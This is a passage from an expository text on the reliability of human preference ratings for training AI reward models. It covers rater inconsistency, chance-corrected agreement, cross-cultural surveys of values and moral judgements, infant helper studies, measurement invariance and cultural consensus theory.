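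Ghafouri and colleagues recommend a different treatment for each of their four kinds of response. Developers should drop non-attitudes, which contain nothing to learn. A preference that a rater constructs on the spot carries some information, but another wording might have produced another answer, so developers should ask a better question. Measurement artefacts come from confusion or inattention, as when a rater gives a decent score to a reply that merely repeats the prompt. Developers can reduce these by clarifying the task or screening raters. They should train on genuine preferences, though even these can be unsettled.

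The paper proposes four consistency tests to tell these apart. In the first, raters score the same item twice, some time apart. Someone who gives wildly different scores to the same greeting probably has no opinion about it. In the second, raters score two wordings of the same request, and someone whose score changes with the wording is probably constructing a preference. In the third, they compare the same two replies in both orders, and sensitivity to order suggests a lack of effort. In the fourth, they judge several items that involve the same value. For example, a rater whose scores on privacy questions don't fit together may have no settled position on privacy.

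One objection is that a statistical model of noise could handle all of this by recording a weak preference for reply A when a rater picks it three times in four. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this when the rater weighs real considerations differently from one occasion to the next. But a rater could also pick A three times in four because of the wording or the order of the replies, and a reward model shouldn't learn that.

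### The same rater on a second occasion

Ghafouri and colleagues applied some of these tests to two public datasets. In PRISM, people from many countries scored models' replies in conversation, and some scored the same exchange more than once. In the other dataset, from *PluriHarms* (2026), raters in the United States scored the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100.

The researchers looked for pairs of very similar items that the same person had scored, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. They found that 136 of 683 pairs were inconsistent in PRISM (20 per cent) and 240 of 673 in the harm ratings (36 per cent). A few careless people can't explain this, because the median rater was inconsistent on 56 per cent of their own similar pairs in PRISM and 37 per cent in the harm ratings.

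The overall rate for PRISM depends heavily on which pairs one counts. An appendix counts a much larger set at the same level of similarity and finds 24,138 of 43,933 inconsistent, or 55 per cent. The overall rate for the harm ratings is based on 673 observations from only seven pairs of prompts, and in four of those pairs the researchers themselves thought one prompt more harmful than the other. For example, one prompt asks how a school records and shares grades, and its partner asks what personal details the school keeps. A rater who gave the second a much higher score had noticed a real difference. By the definitions in the appendix, about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" pairs of ratings reflected differences of this kind, in the direction the researchers expected.

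The other three pairs are better evidence, because they make the same request in different words.

| Request | Average score, first wording | Average score, second wording | Raters whose scores differed by more than 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app as a security researcher | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Where a bank's executives studied | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |

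More than a fifth of raters changed their score for the app request by over 30 points, but the averages differ by only about one point because the changes cancelled out. In a large pool, such changes have little effect on the average. The new wording of the reactor request lowered the average by 15 points, and one rater went from 100 to 0. Adding raters wouldn't remove this shift in the average, since it affects the pool as a whole. However, a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and some raters may have thought that a plan "ignoring alarms" really was more dangerous.

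For PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues narrowed the 136 pairs to 44 in which the prompt, reply and model were all identical, and classified these by hand. They counted 25 non-attitudes, 14 constructed preferences, 4 measurement artefacts, and 1 genuine but unsettled preference. One person scored the same polite answer to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another scored the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced one time and evasive the other.

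Forty-four cases is a very small sample. The researchers also chose them for being inconsistent, so they don't show how common non-attitudes are among raters in general. The researchers classified all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes, but they used the type of content to help classify the cases, so this result partly follows from the method. Some of the inconsistent scores may also reflect what each reply was compared with. PRISM participants first saw replies from several models side by side, and a plain greeting might deserve 100 next to three bad replies and 50 next to three equally good ones.

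### Removing the inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inconsistency also biases the pooled result. They grouped the harm prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and measured how much each rater's scores varied within a theme compared with a random selection of that rater's scores. The more consistent half of the raters scored prompts 13.2 points higher for harm on average. When the researchers removed the inconsistent raters and took the majority among small samples, 18.6 per cent of prompts changed label between "harmful" and "not harmful". The appendix reports that 17 prompts changed when only the more consistent half voted and 11 when only the less consistent half did, but it gives no total to connect these counts to the percentage.

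This measure compares a rater's scores across different prompts on the same theme, without asking anyone the same question twice. Those prompts can differ a lot, so a rater who gives 10 to a question about storing passwords and 95 to a request for help with stalking will look less consistent than one who gives 80 to everything about privacy. The raters who looked less consistent may have had less stable opinions, or they may have paid more attention to the individual prompts.

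Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing or down-weighting inconsistent raters improves a reward model. Doing so would almost certainly change the makeup of the pool. If consistent raters are also stricter, a developer who keeps only them replaces a mixed pool with a strict one. The developer might not notice, because age, income, politics and the other traits the researchers tested explained almost none of the difference in consistency between raters.

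Repeating some items is a cheap way to measure how consistent each rater is. The paper suggests repeating 5 to 8 per cent of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat. For 10,000 ratings at 50 cents each, a 5 per cent repeat rate adds \$250 to the \$5,000 budget. The paper recommends 15 to 20 repeats per rater, which is enough to identify people who answer almost at random but not to rank the rest. For a rater who repeats 80 per cent of her choices, the estimate would have a standard error of about 9 percentage points.

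### Correcting agreement for chance

The usual way to correct two raters' agreement for chance is Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of items on which they agree. The other term, $p_e$, is the share on which they would agree if each gave the same answers as often as before, but at random. Kappa is 1 when they always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance.

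Suppose two raters each accept 90 of 100 replies and agree on 84. Random answers at those rates would agree on $0.9^2+0.1^2=82$ per cent, so kappa is $0.02/0.18$, or about 0.11. If each had accepted 50 replies and they still agreed on 84, chance agreement would be only 50 per cent, and kappa would be 0.68. Raw agreement is 84 per cent in both cases, but only the second gives much reason to think that the raters were responding to the same things. We can't tell from kappa what those things were, since two raters who always choose the longer reply also have a kappa of 1.

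Kappa also depends on which replies the raters compare. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) cites figures from a 2020 OpenAI project in which researchers compared summaries. The researchers agreed about 65 per cent of the time on the hardest comparisons, between two summaries by the same model, and about 80 per cent on the easiest. With a chance rate of 50 per cent, kappa is about 0.3 for the hardest comparisons and 0.6 for the easiest, even though researchers from the same team made both. A developer can therefore raise agreement by choosing pairs in which one reply is obviously better. Agreement rose to about 95 per cent when the researchers discussed the comparisons, but readers can't tell from that figure whether they pointed out each other's oversights or some of them gave way.

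Gooding and Mansoor then tested whether developers should prefer comparisons with high agreement. They built four training sets of 2,000 comparisons each from the same project's data: one with the highest agreement, one with the lowest, one with a spread of agreement levels, and one chosen at random. The reward model trained on the spread was the most accurate on new comparisons, and the one trained on low agreement was clearly the worst.

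The training sets also affected which qualities the models scored well. The researchers compared each model's scores with experts' ratings of other summaries, using a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1. The model trained on high agreement matched the experts more closely on whether a summary was faithful to its source (0.75, against 0.35 for the model trained on the spread). The model trained on the spread matched them more closely on whether a summary picked out the important content (0.74 against 0.51). A plausible reason is that people agree more readily about factual mistakes than about what matters in a story. If that also holds for chatbots, developers who trained only on near-unanimous comparisons would get a reward model that is good at detecting errors but poor at judging what users need to hear.

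### When raters may accept several replies

A forced choice between two replies can produce a majority for one even when everyone finds both acceptable, and the data won't show that the other reply was acceptable too. For example, a Malaysian could reasonably date the country's independence to 1957, when Malaya became independent, or to 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia.

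Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, let 20 Malaysian participants accept as many replies as they liked. Three language models each replied once to 107 prompts based on topics from Malaysian online discussions, such as language, religion and work. Three randomly assigned participants marked each reply acceptable or not and briefly explained why. For 85 of the 107 prompts (79 per cent), at least two of the three participants accepted two or more replies. A rule that keeps only the most popular reply would have discarded the others, which the paper calls hidden consensus.

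The paper gives no chance baseline for the 79 per cent, but its totals are enough for an independent calculation. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 replies they judged, so the acceptance rate is $p=0.649$. Suppose every judgement were an independent draw at that rate. The chance that at least two of three participants accept a given reply is then

$$q=3p^2(1-p)+p^3\approx 0.717,$$

and the chance that this happens for at least two of the three replies to a prompt is

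$$3q^2(1-q)+q^3\approx 0.805.$$

About 80 per cent of prompts would therefore show the pattern even if no two participants shared a view about any reply. The paper's other counts are also close to what independent draws would produce.

| | Observed | Independent draws |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts with two or more majority-accepted replies | 79.4% | 80.5% |
| Prompts with exactly one | 19.6% | 17.2% |
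| Prompts with two or more unanimously accepted replies | 21.5% | 18.3% |
| Prompts with a tie for the most accepted reply | 41.1% | 45.9% |
| Occasions when a participant accepted more than one reply | 70.1% | 71.7% |

An appendix to the paper considers whether some participants accepted replies indiscriminately. It reports that between 71 and 100 per cent of each participant's acceptances went to replies that a majority accepted, and that this share was no lower for participants who accepted more replies. But an acceptance counts towards a majority whenever at least one of the other two participants agrees. If participants accepted replies independently of one another, that would happen 88 per cent of the time, however freely the participant accepted replies, so indiscriminate acceptance would produce the same pattern.

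Chua and colleagues also report that choosing a single winner distorts the ranking. Reply A won 57 prompts, B won 36 and C won 14, although majorities accepted the three almost equally often. The gap may result from how the researchers broke ties, which the paper doesn't specify. If ties went to the reply that came first alphabetically, independent draws would give A about 56 wins, B 31 and C 19.

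People with real but unrelated opinions would produce the same totals as people guessing, so the baseline doesn't show that participants were guessing. They also wrote a justification for each judgement. The details give some evidence of shared judgement. The winning replies received 286 acceptances between them, which is possible only if 73 or 74 of them were unanimous, whereas independent draws would give about 66. Together with the 23 prompts that had several unanimous replies, this puts a three-rater version of kappa between 0.08 and 0.30. So although the 79 per cent isn't evidence of it, participants agreed somewhat more than chance about which replies were acceptable.

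The format is still useful because it showed that people accepted about two-thirds of what they read, which a forced choice would have hidden. In the cancer example, if 85 of the 90 raters who preferred the gentler reply would also have accepted the blunter one, developers have much less reason to train a model never to write it.

### What divided raters disagree about

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied why raters disagreed in two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which several people judged each pair of replies. HelpSteer2 had about 12,000 pairs, with three to five raters for each. Raters chose different winners in 39 per cent of the MultiPref pairs and 24 per cent of the HelpSteer2 pairs, even after the researchers excluded cases where nobody had more than a slight preference. A version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small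 ones was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2.

The researchers read samples of the divided pairs and developed ten categories of disagreement in four groups. Often the prompt was ambiguous and each reply answered a different reading of it. When someone asked a model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server, one reply described the software and the other showed a command prompt. Many disagreements were about style (length, formatting, technical level or literary taste). Others were about refusals, including cases where both replies refused but in different ways. The last group was errors, which one rater may miss or judge less serious than another. A pair could belong to several categories.

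| Feature of the divided pairs | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Literary taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors | 14% | 24% |
| Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |

Zhang and colleagues found that errors account for a minority of disagreements and conclude that most come from individual preferences. They also found that raters favour longer replies on average but often disagree about how long a reply should be, so a majority for the longer reply may come from a divided pool.

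The evidence for the conclusion is indirect, though, because the researchers inferred the causes from the text of the replies and didn't ask the raters. To show that length caused the disagreements, they would also need to know how often replies differed in length when raters agreed. And with only one label from each rater, they couldn't separate lasting differences in taste from wavering.

Some datasets show less disagreement than the raters expressed. The public version of HelpSteer2 that Zhang and colleagues started from had about 10,000 pairs, because its creators had removed pairs with high disagreement. Agreement measured in that version would reflect this filtering as well as the raters' judgments.

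### How reward models treat a divided pool

Ideally, a reward model would give two replies similar scores when raters are divided and very different scores when they agree. Zhang and colleagues trained several standard models and found that the gap between scores was similar in both cases. One model, trained on labels that combined all the raters, predicted HelpSteer2's 1-to-5 helpfulness scores. On average, it put the two replies 1.57 points apart when raters agreed on a winner and 1.34 points apart when some raters strongly preferred one reply and others strongly preferred the other. Training on every rater's label separately didn't solve the problem.

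An AI judge picked a winner about as often in MultiPref pairs where people were divided (74 per cent) as in pairs where they agreed (73 per cent). Developers who replace human raters with such a judge would therefore usually get a clear verdict even on questions that divide people.

To predict disagreement among raters, Zhang and colleagues trained models that give each reply a range of scores instead of a single number. The first design predicts an average score and a variance, which represents how much raters would differ. For any pair of replies, these predictions give a range of possible score gaps. A gap below 0.5 counts as a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a strong one. Training adjusts the model until the predicted shares of ties, slight preferences and strong preferences match the raters' labels. The method also assumes that someone who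 likes a reply will probably like a similar one. The second design predicts how many raters would give a reply each score from 1 to 5.

The researchers then tested how well each model could tell a pair that strongly divided raters from one on which they agreed. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time, and the standard models did slightly worse. The first design, which uses averages and variances, scored 62 per cent on MultiPref and 58 per cent on HelpSteer2, and the second scored 65 per cent on HelpSteer2. The first design also predicted raters' choices as accurately as the standard models, at about 66 and 68 per cent. An earlier version of the idea, from Siththaranjan and colleagues, was much less accurate.

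A success rate of 62 per cent is modest but enough to help researchers find divisive prompts. Zhang and colleagues used the second design to rank the prompts in WildBench, a public test of chatbots, and read the 50 rated most divisive. In 21 of them, some models complied and others refused, and WildBench's AI judge always preferred the reply that complied. The researchers recommend removing such prompts from general tests. That is reasonable for comparing models on questions with a clear answer, but a test without divisive prompts can't show how a model handles disagreement.

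A high predicted variance could mean that raters hold firm opposing views, have weak preferences or are guessing, and a low one doesn't show why they agree.

### Raters the model has never seen

Before most of these studies, Ouyang and colleagues (2022) checked whether InstructGPT's reward model had learned only the tastes of particular raters. In *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*, they divided their raters into five groups, trained a reward model on comparisons from four, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this with each group in turn. The models correctly predicted 69.6 per cent of the choices made by raters they hadn't learned from, compared with 72.4 per cent for raters they had. The raters agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time.

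The drop of less than 3 points shows that most of what the models had learned applied to other people in the pool. It doesn't show what they had learned. Suppose every rater in a pool picked the longer reply 70 per cent of the time. A reward model that had learned only to prefer longer replies would correctly predict 70 per cent of the choices in every group, whether or not it had been trained on that group.

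InstructGPT's raters had passed the same screening and worked from the same instructions, and most were English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. Ouyang and colleagues could partly check the effect of screening because they also hired people from the same vendors who hadn't taken the screening test or produced any training data. These people agreed with one another 77 per cent of the time and preferred InstructGPT's replies to GPT-3's about as often as the original raters did. Screening therefore probably doesn't explain most of the agreement, but the recruitment channels and instructions still might.

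Suppose that one culture's manners explain the 90 votes for the gentler reply to the cancer patient. The 90 raters would choose it again a month later, with the replies in either order, and under any fair wording of the question. They wouldn't choose a "no opinion" option, and most might reject the blunter reply if they could accept or reject each one separately. A reward model trained on 80 of the 100 raters would predict the other 20 well. The preference would count as genuine by every test in these studies, and for these raters it is. Finding out whether people elsewhere share it would require raters from elsewhere, but both *PluriHarms* and HelpSteer2 used only raters in the United States.

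## Surveys that compare people across countries and groups

Several research teams have asked people in many countries to judge the same model replies or answer the same questions about values. If raters in Lagos and Lyon make the same choices, the manners of one culture are unlikely to explain their agreement. It could still come from the choice of replies, the wording of the questions, or customs that have spread between countries.

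### What people want from an AI's replies

At the end of 2023, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024). They first asked participants what mattered in a language model, then had them talk to 21 models and score the replies from 1 to 100. Participants agreed that factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness were important, rating each between 86 and 89 out of 100 on average, with little spread. They rated the importance of a model reflecting their own values at 54 on average, with answers spread widely on both sides.

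The scores for actual replies varied with the people giving them. Mistral-7B, a small French model, ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than overall, and Llama-7B ranked seven places lower in Asia. Some of these shifts are probably due to chance, because Kirk and colleagues found that random groups of 100 participants also produced noticeably different rankings, and Ghafouri and colleagues later found many inconsistent scores in the same data. But people disagreed even when they had asked the same thing. For example, seven religious and seven non-religious participants wrote near-identical prompts asking whether God exists, and they still differed over the replies.

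No model came close to pleasing everyone. When Americans saw the most popular model next to three others picked at random, they preferred it 45 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent expected by chance. Who chose the model also mattered. A model chosen by 100 white Americans tended to satisfy the American sample slightly better on average than one chosen by a representative group of 100 Americans, but it satisfied the non-white participants less.

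PRISM's participants all used English, and the researchers encouraged them to raise controversial subjects. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports a Meta survey that used more ordinary prompts, such as a request for help talking to one's mother. The survey included 3,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India), with samples matched to each national population. Participants read each prompt and picked one of four replies. One was the model Llama's default reply. The researchers chose the other three to differ in values, with two leaning in opposite directions and one balanced. Most of the sets varied along two dimensions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones, the other from economic and physical security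 to self-expression.

Countries differ a good deal on both dimensions in the World Values Survey, but they hardly differed in Meta's survey. Scores in all five countries clustered around "balanced", although people within each country varied widely. The researchers suggest this was because the prompts were everyday and non-political, whereas the World Values Survey's questions cover God, abortion and national pride.

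Random choices may also explain some of the variety within countries and some of the similarity between them. Each participant saw 20 prompts, about 14 of them on these two dimensions, and the main analysis excluded choices of the default reply. Americans chose the default 61 per cent of the time, so a typical American's score on each dimension rests on about three choices. Someone who picked at random among the other three replies would score exactly "balanced" about a quarter of the time and otherwise land on one side or the other. Any country full of such people would show a wide spread centred on "balanced". Scoring each person separately on two halves of their prompts would show how much of the pattern is due to chance.

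People in different countries chose the default reply at very different rates. Italians chose it 53 per cent of the time, the French 51 per cent, Brazilians 45 per cent and Indians only 35 per cent. The reply usually leaned secular or towards self-expression, but it may also have differed from the other replies in style, so we can't tell whether people liked its values or its style.

Zhang and colleagues also found that raters can agree by accident because the replies they choose between are too alike. When the Meta team sampled four replies from a language model in the usual way, the set included at least one with traditional values only 15 per cent of the time on average, and at least one that emphasised security 30 per cent of the time. Suppose a user says "I'm struggling with a loss", and every candidate says that healing takes time. A religious rater who would have wanted a mention of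 faith can only pick the best of the secular replies, and may well pick the same one as a secular rater. The data will then show agreement, even though neither rater was asked to choose between a religious reply and a secular one. Telling the model to write four replies "that represent diverse values" raised the two figures to 60 and 53 per cent. The team used this method to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 raters in the same five countries. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can observe agreement on those prompts instead of assuming it.

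### Agreement with a company's rules

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compared the Model Spec, the company's public document on how its models should behave, with the preferences of about 1,000 people living in 19 countries. Each person ranked four replies to each of 5 to 20 prompts, without reading the Spec. The researchers then had GPT-5 Thinking rank the same replies by applying the Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80 per cent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, admitting uncertainty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreement clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

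The 80 per cent figure measures how often participants agreed with a model, not how often they agreed with one another. The model's reading of the Spec was not neutral, because OpenAI had already trained it on human preference data, and this may partly explain the agreement. About a third of participants lived in the United States, and all of them read English. The published account doesn't break down the results by country, so agreement in a given country could have been far below the 80 per cent average.

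A follow-up in January 2026, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), studied the reasons behind participants' rankings. After ranking the replies, the same participants rated six ready-made criteria for each prompt, from −10 ("avoid this") to 10 ("do this"), and could add their own. The cleaned dataset has 986 prompts and around 15,000 criteria.

Some of these criteria conflict. When a user asked about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, participants gave positive average ratings both to leaving out religious commentary unless the user asks for it and to including relevant Islamic context. The rankings alone don't show which of the two counted in the winning reply's favour. A shorter version of the dataset keeps up to four highly rated criteria per prompt and drops the ones that conflict, which makes the participants look more united than they were. Participants also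 saw only the ready-made criteria and not the ones other participants added, so most of the added criteria have a rating from just one person.

Hitzig and colleagues then tested the criteria on new replies with 685 of the original participants and 297 new ones from 31 countries. In both groups, people preferred the reply that better met the criteria a little over 60 per cent of the time. A score based on the criteria also matched the combined ranking of all participants on about three-quarters of the pairs. The similar results in both groups are some evidence that the reasons were not peculiar to the first pool. They are weaker evidence that those reasons influenced anyone's choices, because people wrote and rated the criteria after they had chosen and may have been justifying choices they had made on other grounds.

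### Differences that carry over into a trained model

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, traced differences between groups through to model training. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five replies to prompts about gender, using five scales that included toxicity, helpfulness and emotional awareness. The replies came from a model without safety training, so many were objectionable.

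Men rated the replies as 18 per cent less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them as about 27 per cent more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them as 44 per cent more emotionally aware than white participants did. These figures come from a regression on ordered categories, so they probably describe differences in the odds of giving a higher rating, not in the rating itself. Ali and colleagues highlight no differences between Americans and Germans.

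They also report that raters disagreed about 85.3 per cent of the replies, but this figure counts any difference on a five-point scale as disagreement. If three raters each had a 60 per cent chance of giving the same score and otherwise picked at random, they would differ on 78 per cent of replies. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance and is interpreted on the same scale as kappa, is more informative. Even within each group (women, men, liberals, conservatives, white and Black raters), people agreed only moderately about toxicity, with an alpha between 0.33 and 0.44.

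Training models on ratings from liberals rather than conservatives improved emotional awareness by 5.0 percentage points. Training on ratings from white rather than Black raters improved it by 4.7 points, and training on ratings from women rather than men improved the result on toxicity by 3.4 points. The treatment of disagreement had a larger effect, with training on every rater's score reducing toxicity by about 53 per cent more than training on the majority's choice. Developers should therefore consider how they combine ratings at least as carefully as whom they ask.

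### Values and judgements that recur

Studies outside AI have found more agreement across countries than these surveys did. In *Value Hierarchies Across Cultures*, Shalom Schwartz and Anat Bardi (2001) compared how important people considered ten kinds of value as guiding principles. They used roughly representative samples from 13 nations, schoolteachers from 56 and students from 54. People consistently ranked benevolence, self-direction and universalism (concern for everyone's welfare and for nature) highest, while power, tradition and stimulation came last. In 83 per cent of the samples, the ranking correlated at 0.80 or more with the average ranking.

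That correlation still leaves room for real differences. If one society ranked power fifth out of ten values and another ranked it last, their rank correlation would still be 0.82 as long as they put the other nine values in the same order. Schwartz and Bardi explain the common order by what any society needs to function, such as cooperation within families and a willingness to work. The explanation is plausible, but it concerns values that societies must teach, and people needn't be born with those values.

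In *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019), Oliver Scott Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse looked for shared rules instead of ratings. They searched anthropologists' descriptions of 60 societies for moral judgements of seven kinds of cooperative behaviour: helping kin, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly, and respecting other people's property. In 961 of the 962 cases where they found a judgement, the society approved of the behaviour. The exception came from Chuuk, in Micronesia, where people admired open theft as a display of dominance.

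The researchers found most of the seven rules in most of the societies. When a society's description doesn't mention a rule, the society may lack it, or the anthropologist may not have recorded it. Because the rules also tell people whom to favour, people who share them can want incompatible things. Two clans may fight each other because they both prize loyalty and courage, much as Kant's two kings were in conflict because they both wanted Milan.

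Judgements about particular cases show a similar mixture. Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and Variations in Moral Decisions Made in 42 Countries by 70,000 Participants*, asked visitors to a website about three versions of the trolley problem, in which someone can save five people from a runaway trolley, but one other person will die as a result.

| Version | What saves the five | Approved |
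|---|---|---|
| Switch | Diverting the trolley to a side track where one person stands | 81% |
| Loop | Diverting it to a track that loops back, where one person's body stops it | 72% |
| Footbridge | Pushing one person off a bridge into its path | 51% |

In all 42 countries, people approved of the first case most and the last, the push, least. Approval rates varied widely. The push averaged 51 per cent, and a majority accepted it in some countries and rejected it in others. A reward model could learn the order from raters in any of these countries, but whether it learned to endorse the push would depend on where its raters lived.

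Awad and colleagues think the common order comes from basic features of human thinking rather than culture. If so, the agreement is robust, but it isn't obviously grounded, because philosophers still dispute whether pushing someone is morally worse than pulling a lever or only feels worse. People might share a reason for the order or only a reflex. The participants also chose to visit a website about moral dilemmas, so they don't represent their countries.

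### Infants as a test

Agreement among adults may come from upbringing, so researchers can try to test people who have had very little of it. Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom (2007), in *Social Evaluation by Preverbal Infants*, showed infants a wooden shape with eyes that tried to climb a hill. One character pushed it up, and another pushed it down. When offered both characters, 14 of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds reached for the helper. If the infants had reached at random, a result this lopsided would occur less than twice in a million tries. Many people took the finding as evidence that humans prefer helpers before anyone teaches them to.

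A result that chance can't explain can still be misinterpreted. In *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?*, Damian Scarf and colleagues (2012) noticed that the climber in the earlier experiment bounced at the top after the helper pushed it up. When they made it bounce at the bottom instead, after the hinderer pushed it down, infants tended to choose the hinderer. Hamlin disputed that the bouncing explained the infants' choices and noted other differences between the two experiments, including where the climber's eyes pointed.

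*Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (Kelsey Lucca and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of ManyBabies 4, in which 37 laboratories on five continents repeated the hill experiment under a plan fixed in advance. Of 1,018 infants tested, 567 met the conditions for inclusion. In the version with a climber, 49.3 per cent chose the helper, about what chance would produce. In a version where the characters pushed an object without eyes, 55.9 per cent chose the one that pushed it up, which also didn't differ reliably from chance.

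The replication is strong evidence against the effect as the 2007 hill experiment measured it. Infants may still prefer helpers, but the preference may be weaker than the first results suggested, appear later, or need a different scene to bring it out. Even a positive result wouldn't have settled what adults want from a cancer diagnosis. For now, the hill experiment isn't good evidence that this part of morality comes before culture.

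### Whether a question means the same thing everywhere

To compare two groups' answers, researchers have to know that the question measures the same thing in both. Survey researchers call this condition measurement invariance. The usual test requires several questions about one attitude and assumes that each answer $x$ depends on the attitude $\eta$ as follows:

$$x = \tau + \lambda\,\eta + \varepsilon .$$

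Here $\lambda$ is how strongly the answer responds to the attitude, $\tau$ is the answer that someone with an attitude of zero would give on average, and $\varepsilon$ is error.

Researchers fit this model to all the groups at once and add restrictions one at a time. First they check that the same questions go together in every group. Next they require $\lambda$ to be equal across groups, which lets them compare how the attitude relates to other things, such as age. Finally they require $\tau$ to be equal too, and they can compare the groups' averages only after this step. If a restriction makes the model fit the data clearly worse, invariance fails at that step.

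Differences in how groups report their attitudes can create false agreement as easily as they can hide real agreement. Suppose one group's real rating of a reply is 4 out of 5 and another's is 3, but people in the second group are reluctant to criticise and add a point to their real rating. Both groups will report 4. Adding more raters won't correct this, because everyone in the second group makes the same adjustment.

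Large surveys often fail at this step. In *Bringing Values Back In* (2008), Eldad Davidov, Peter Schmidt and Schwartz tested a version of Schwartz's questionnaire in 20 European countries. It passed the first two steps but not the third, so they could compare how values related to other attitudes but not how much people in each country cared about a value. José Alemán and Dwayne Woods (2016) doubted that the two dimensions of the World Values Survey, which Meta borrowed, are comparable outside a fairly small group of countries. Christian Welzel and Ronald Inglehart, who developed the dimensions, replied that a country's average is meaningful if it predicts what it should, such as how democratic the country is. That defence works better for comparing whole countries than for comparing individual raters.

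The pattern in Ali and colleagues' ratings suggests that Black participants did not simply tend to give high ratings. If they had, they would also have rated the replies higher on toxicity and helpfulness, but the researchers found no reliable difference on either. "Emotionally aware" may still have meant different things to different groups, even though everyone read the same definition. Asking people to choose between replies avoids differences in how they use a scale, but not in how they read a word. A dataset with one comparison per prompt also lacks the set of related questions needed to run the test.

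### Societies that learn from each other

In 1888 the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented a comparison of marriage customs among some 350 peoples to the Anthropological Institute in London. Its president, Francis Galton, asked how many of the peoples were independent cases, since some might have copied a custom from the same source. Anthropologists still call this Galton's problem. If 30 societies inherited a rule from one ancestor, or took it from one empire, they count as one piece of evidence that the rule is universal, not 30.

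The formula for correlated raters also applies to societies. With a correlation of 0.1 between any two of them, 60 societies carry about as much information as nine independent ones. Curry and his co-authors reduced the problem by using a sample of 60 societies from different cultural regions. Contact still can't be ruled out, because traders, missionaries or colonial officials had reached many of these societies before any anthropologist described them.

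Raters of AI replies are much less independent than that. Everyone in PRISM and in the OpenAI survey could read English, and 84 per cent of PRISM's participants had already used language models, directly or inside other products. If people in Kenya and Chile both like a reply that opens with a summary and ends with an offer of more help, they may have learned to like it from the same chatbots. Developers who trained a model on that preference would teach it to imitate earlier models.

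Still, a borrowed custom isn't always an accidental one. Surgeons in Boston demonstrated ether as an anaesthetic in October 1846, and within a year or so surgeons on several continents were using it. All of them were copying the first case, but patients everywhere accepted ether because they wanted to avoid the pain of surgery, so the speed of the copying is evidence of a desire they shared. It is easier to ask what a practice did for the people who adopted it when it spread without pressure than when it arrived with an army.

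### From a value to a choice

People who agree on a value in general may disagree when they apply it. In PRISM, how important participants said a quality was before their conversations was only weakly related to how they later explained their choices of reply, although Kirk and colleagues note that the subject of the conversation and the design of the task may partly explain this. Nearly every society that Schwartz and Bardi studied ranked benevolence near the top of its values, but benevolence alone doesn't decide between the two replies to the cancer patient, because raters could choose either one out of concern.

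In a 2024 survey cited by Chua and colleagues, young Malaysians chose between keeping privileges for the Bumiputera (Malays and indigenous peoples) and treating everyone equally regardless of race and religion. Nationally, 49 per cent favoured the privileges and 48 per cent equal treatment. Among Malays, 73 per cent favoured the privileges, while 65 per cent of respondents in East Malaysia favoured equal treatment. Both sides could sincerely say that they want fairness, though one could mean making up for historical disadvantage and the other applying the same rules to everybody. A survey that measured only whether people want an assistant to be fair would find near-unanimity despite this disagreement.

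People who disagree about values can also agree about replies. The five countries in Meta's survey differ over religion and authority, but their respondents gave similar answers when the task was to write a headline or recommend a trip. Disagreements over principles may never come up in most of the requests an assistant handles. Developers therefore can't infer whether people will agree about replies from whether they agree about values, and have to ask about the replies directly.

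### One answer key, and what it is a key to

Anthropologists often ask questions without knowing the locally correct answers, such as which illnesses people in a town consider contagious. *Culture as Consensus* (Kimball Romney, Susan Weller and William Batchelder, 1986) showed how to work out the answers, and who knows them best, using only the pattern of agreement among the people asked. The method, cultural consensus theory, assumes that a single set of correct answers applies to everyone, that people answer independently, and that each person's knowledge is equally good across all the questions.

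Take questions with yes-or-no answers. Person $i$ knows any given answer with probability $D_i$, which the theory calls competence, and otherwise guesses. Two people always match when both know the answer, and match half the time in every other case. The expected share of matching answers is therefore

$$m_{ij} = D_iD_j + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-D_iD_j), \qquad\text{so}\qquad 2m_{ij}-1 = D_iD_j .$$

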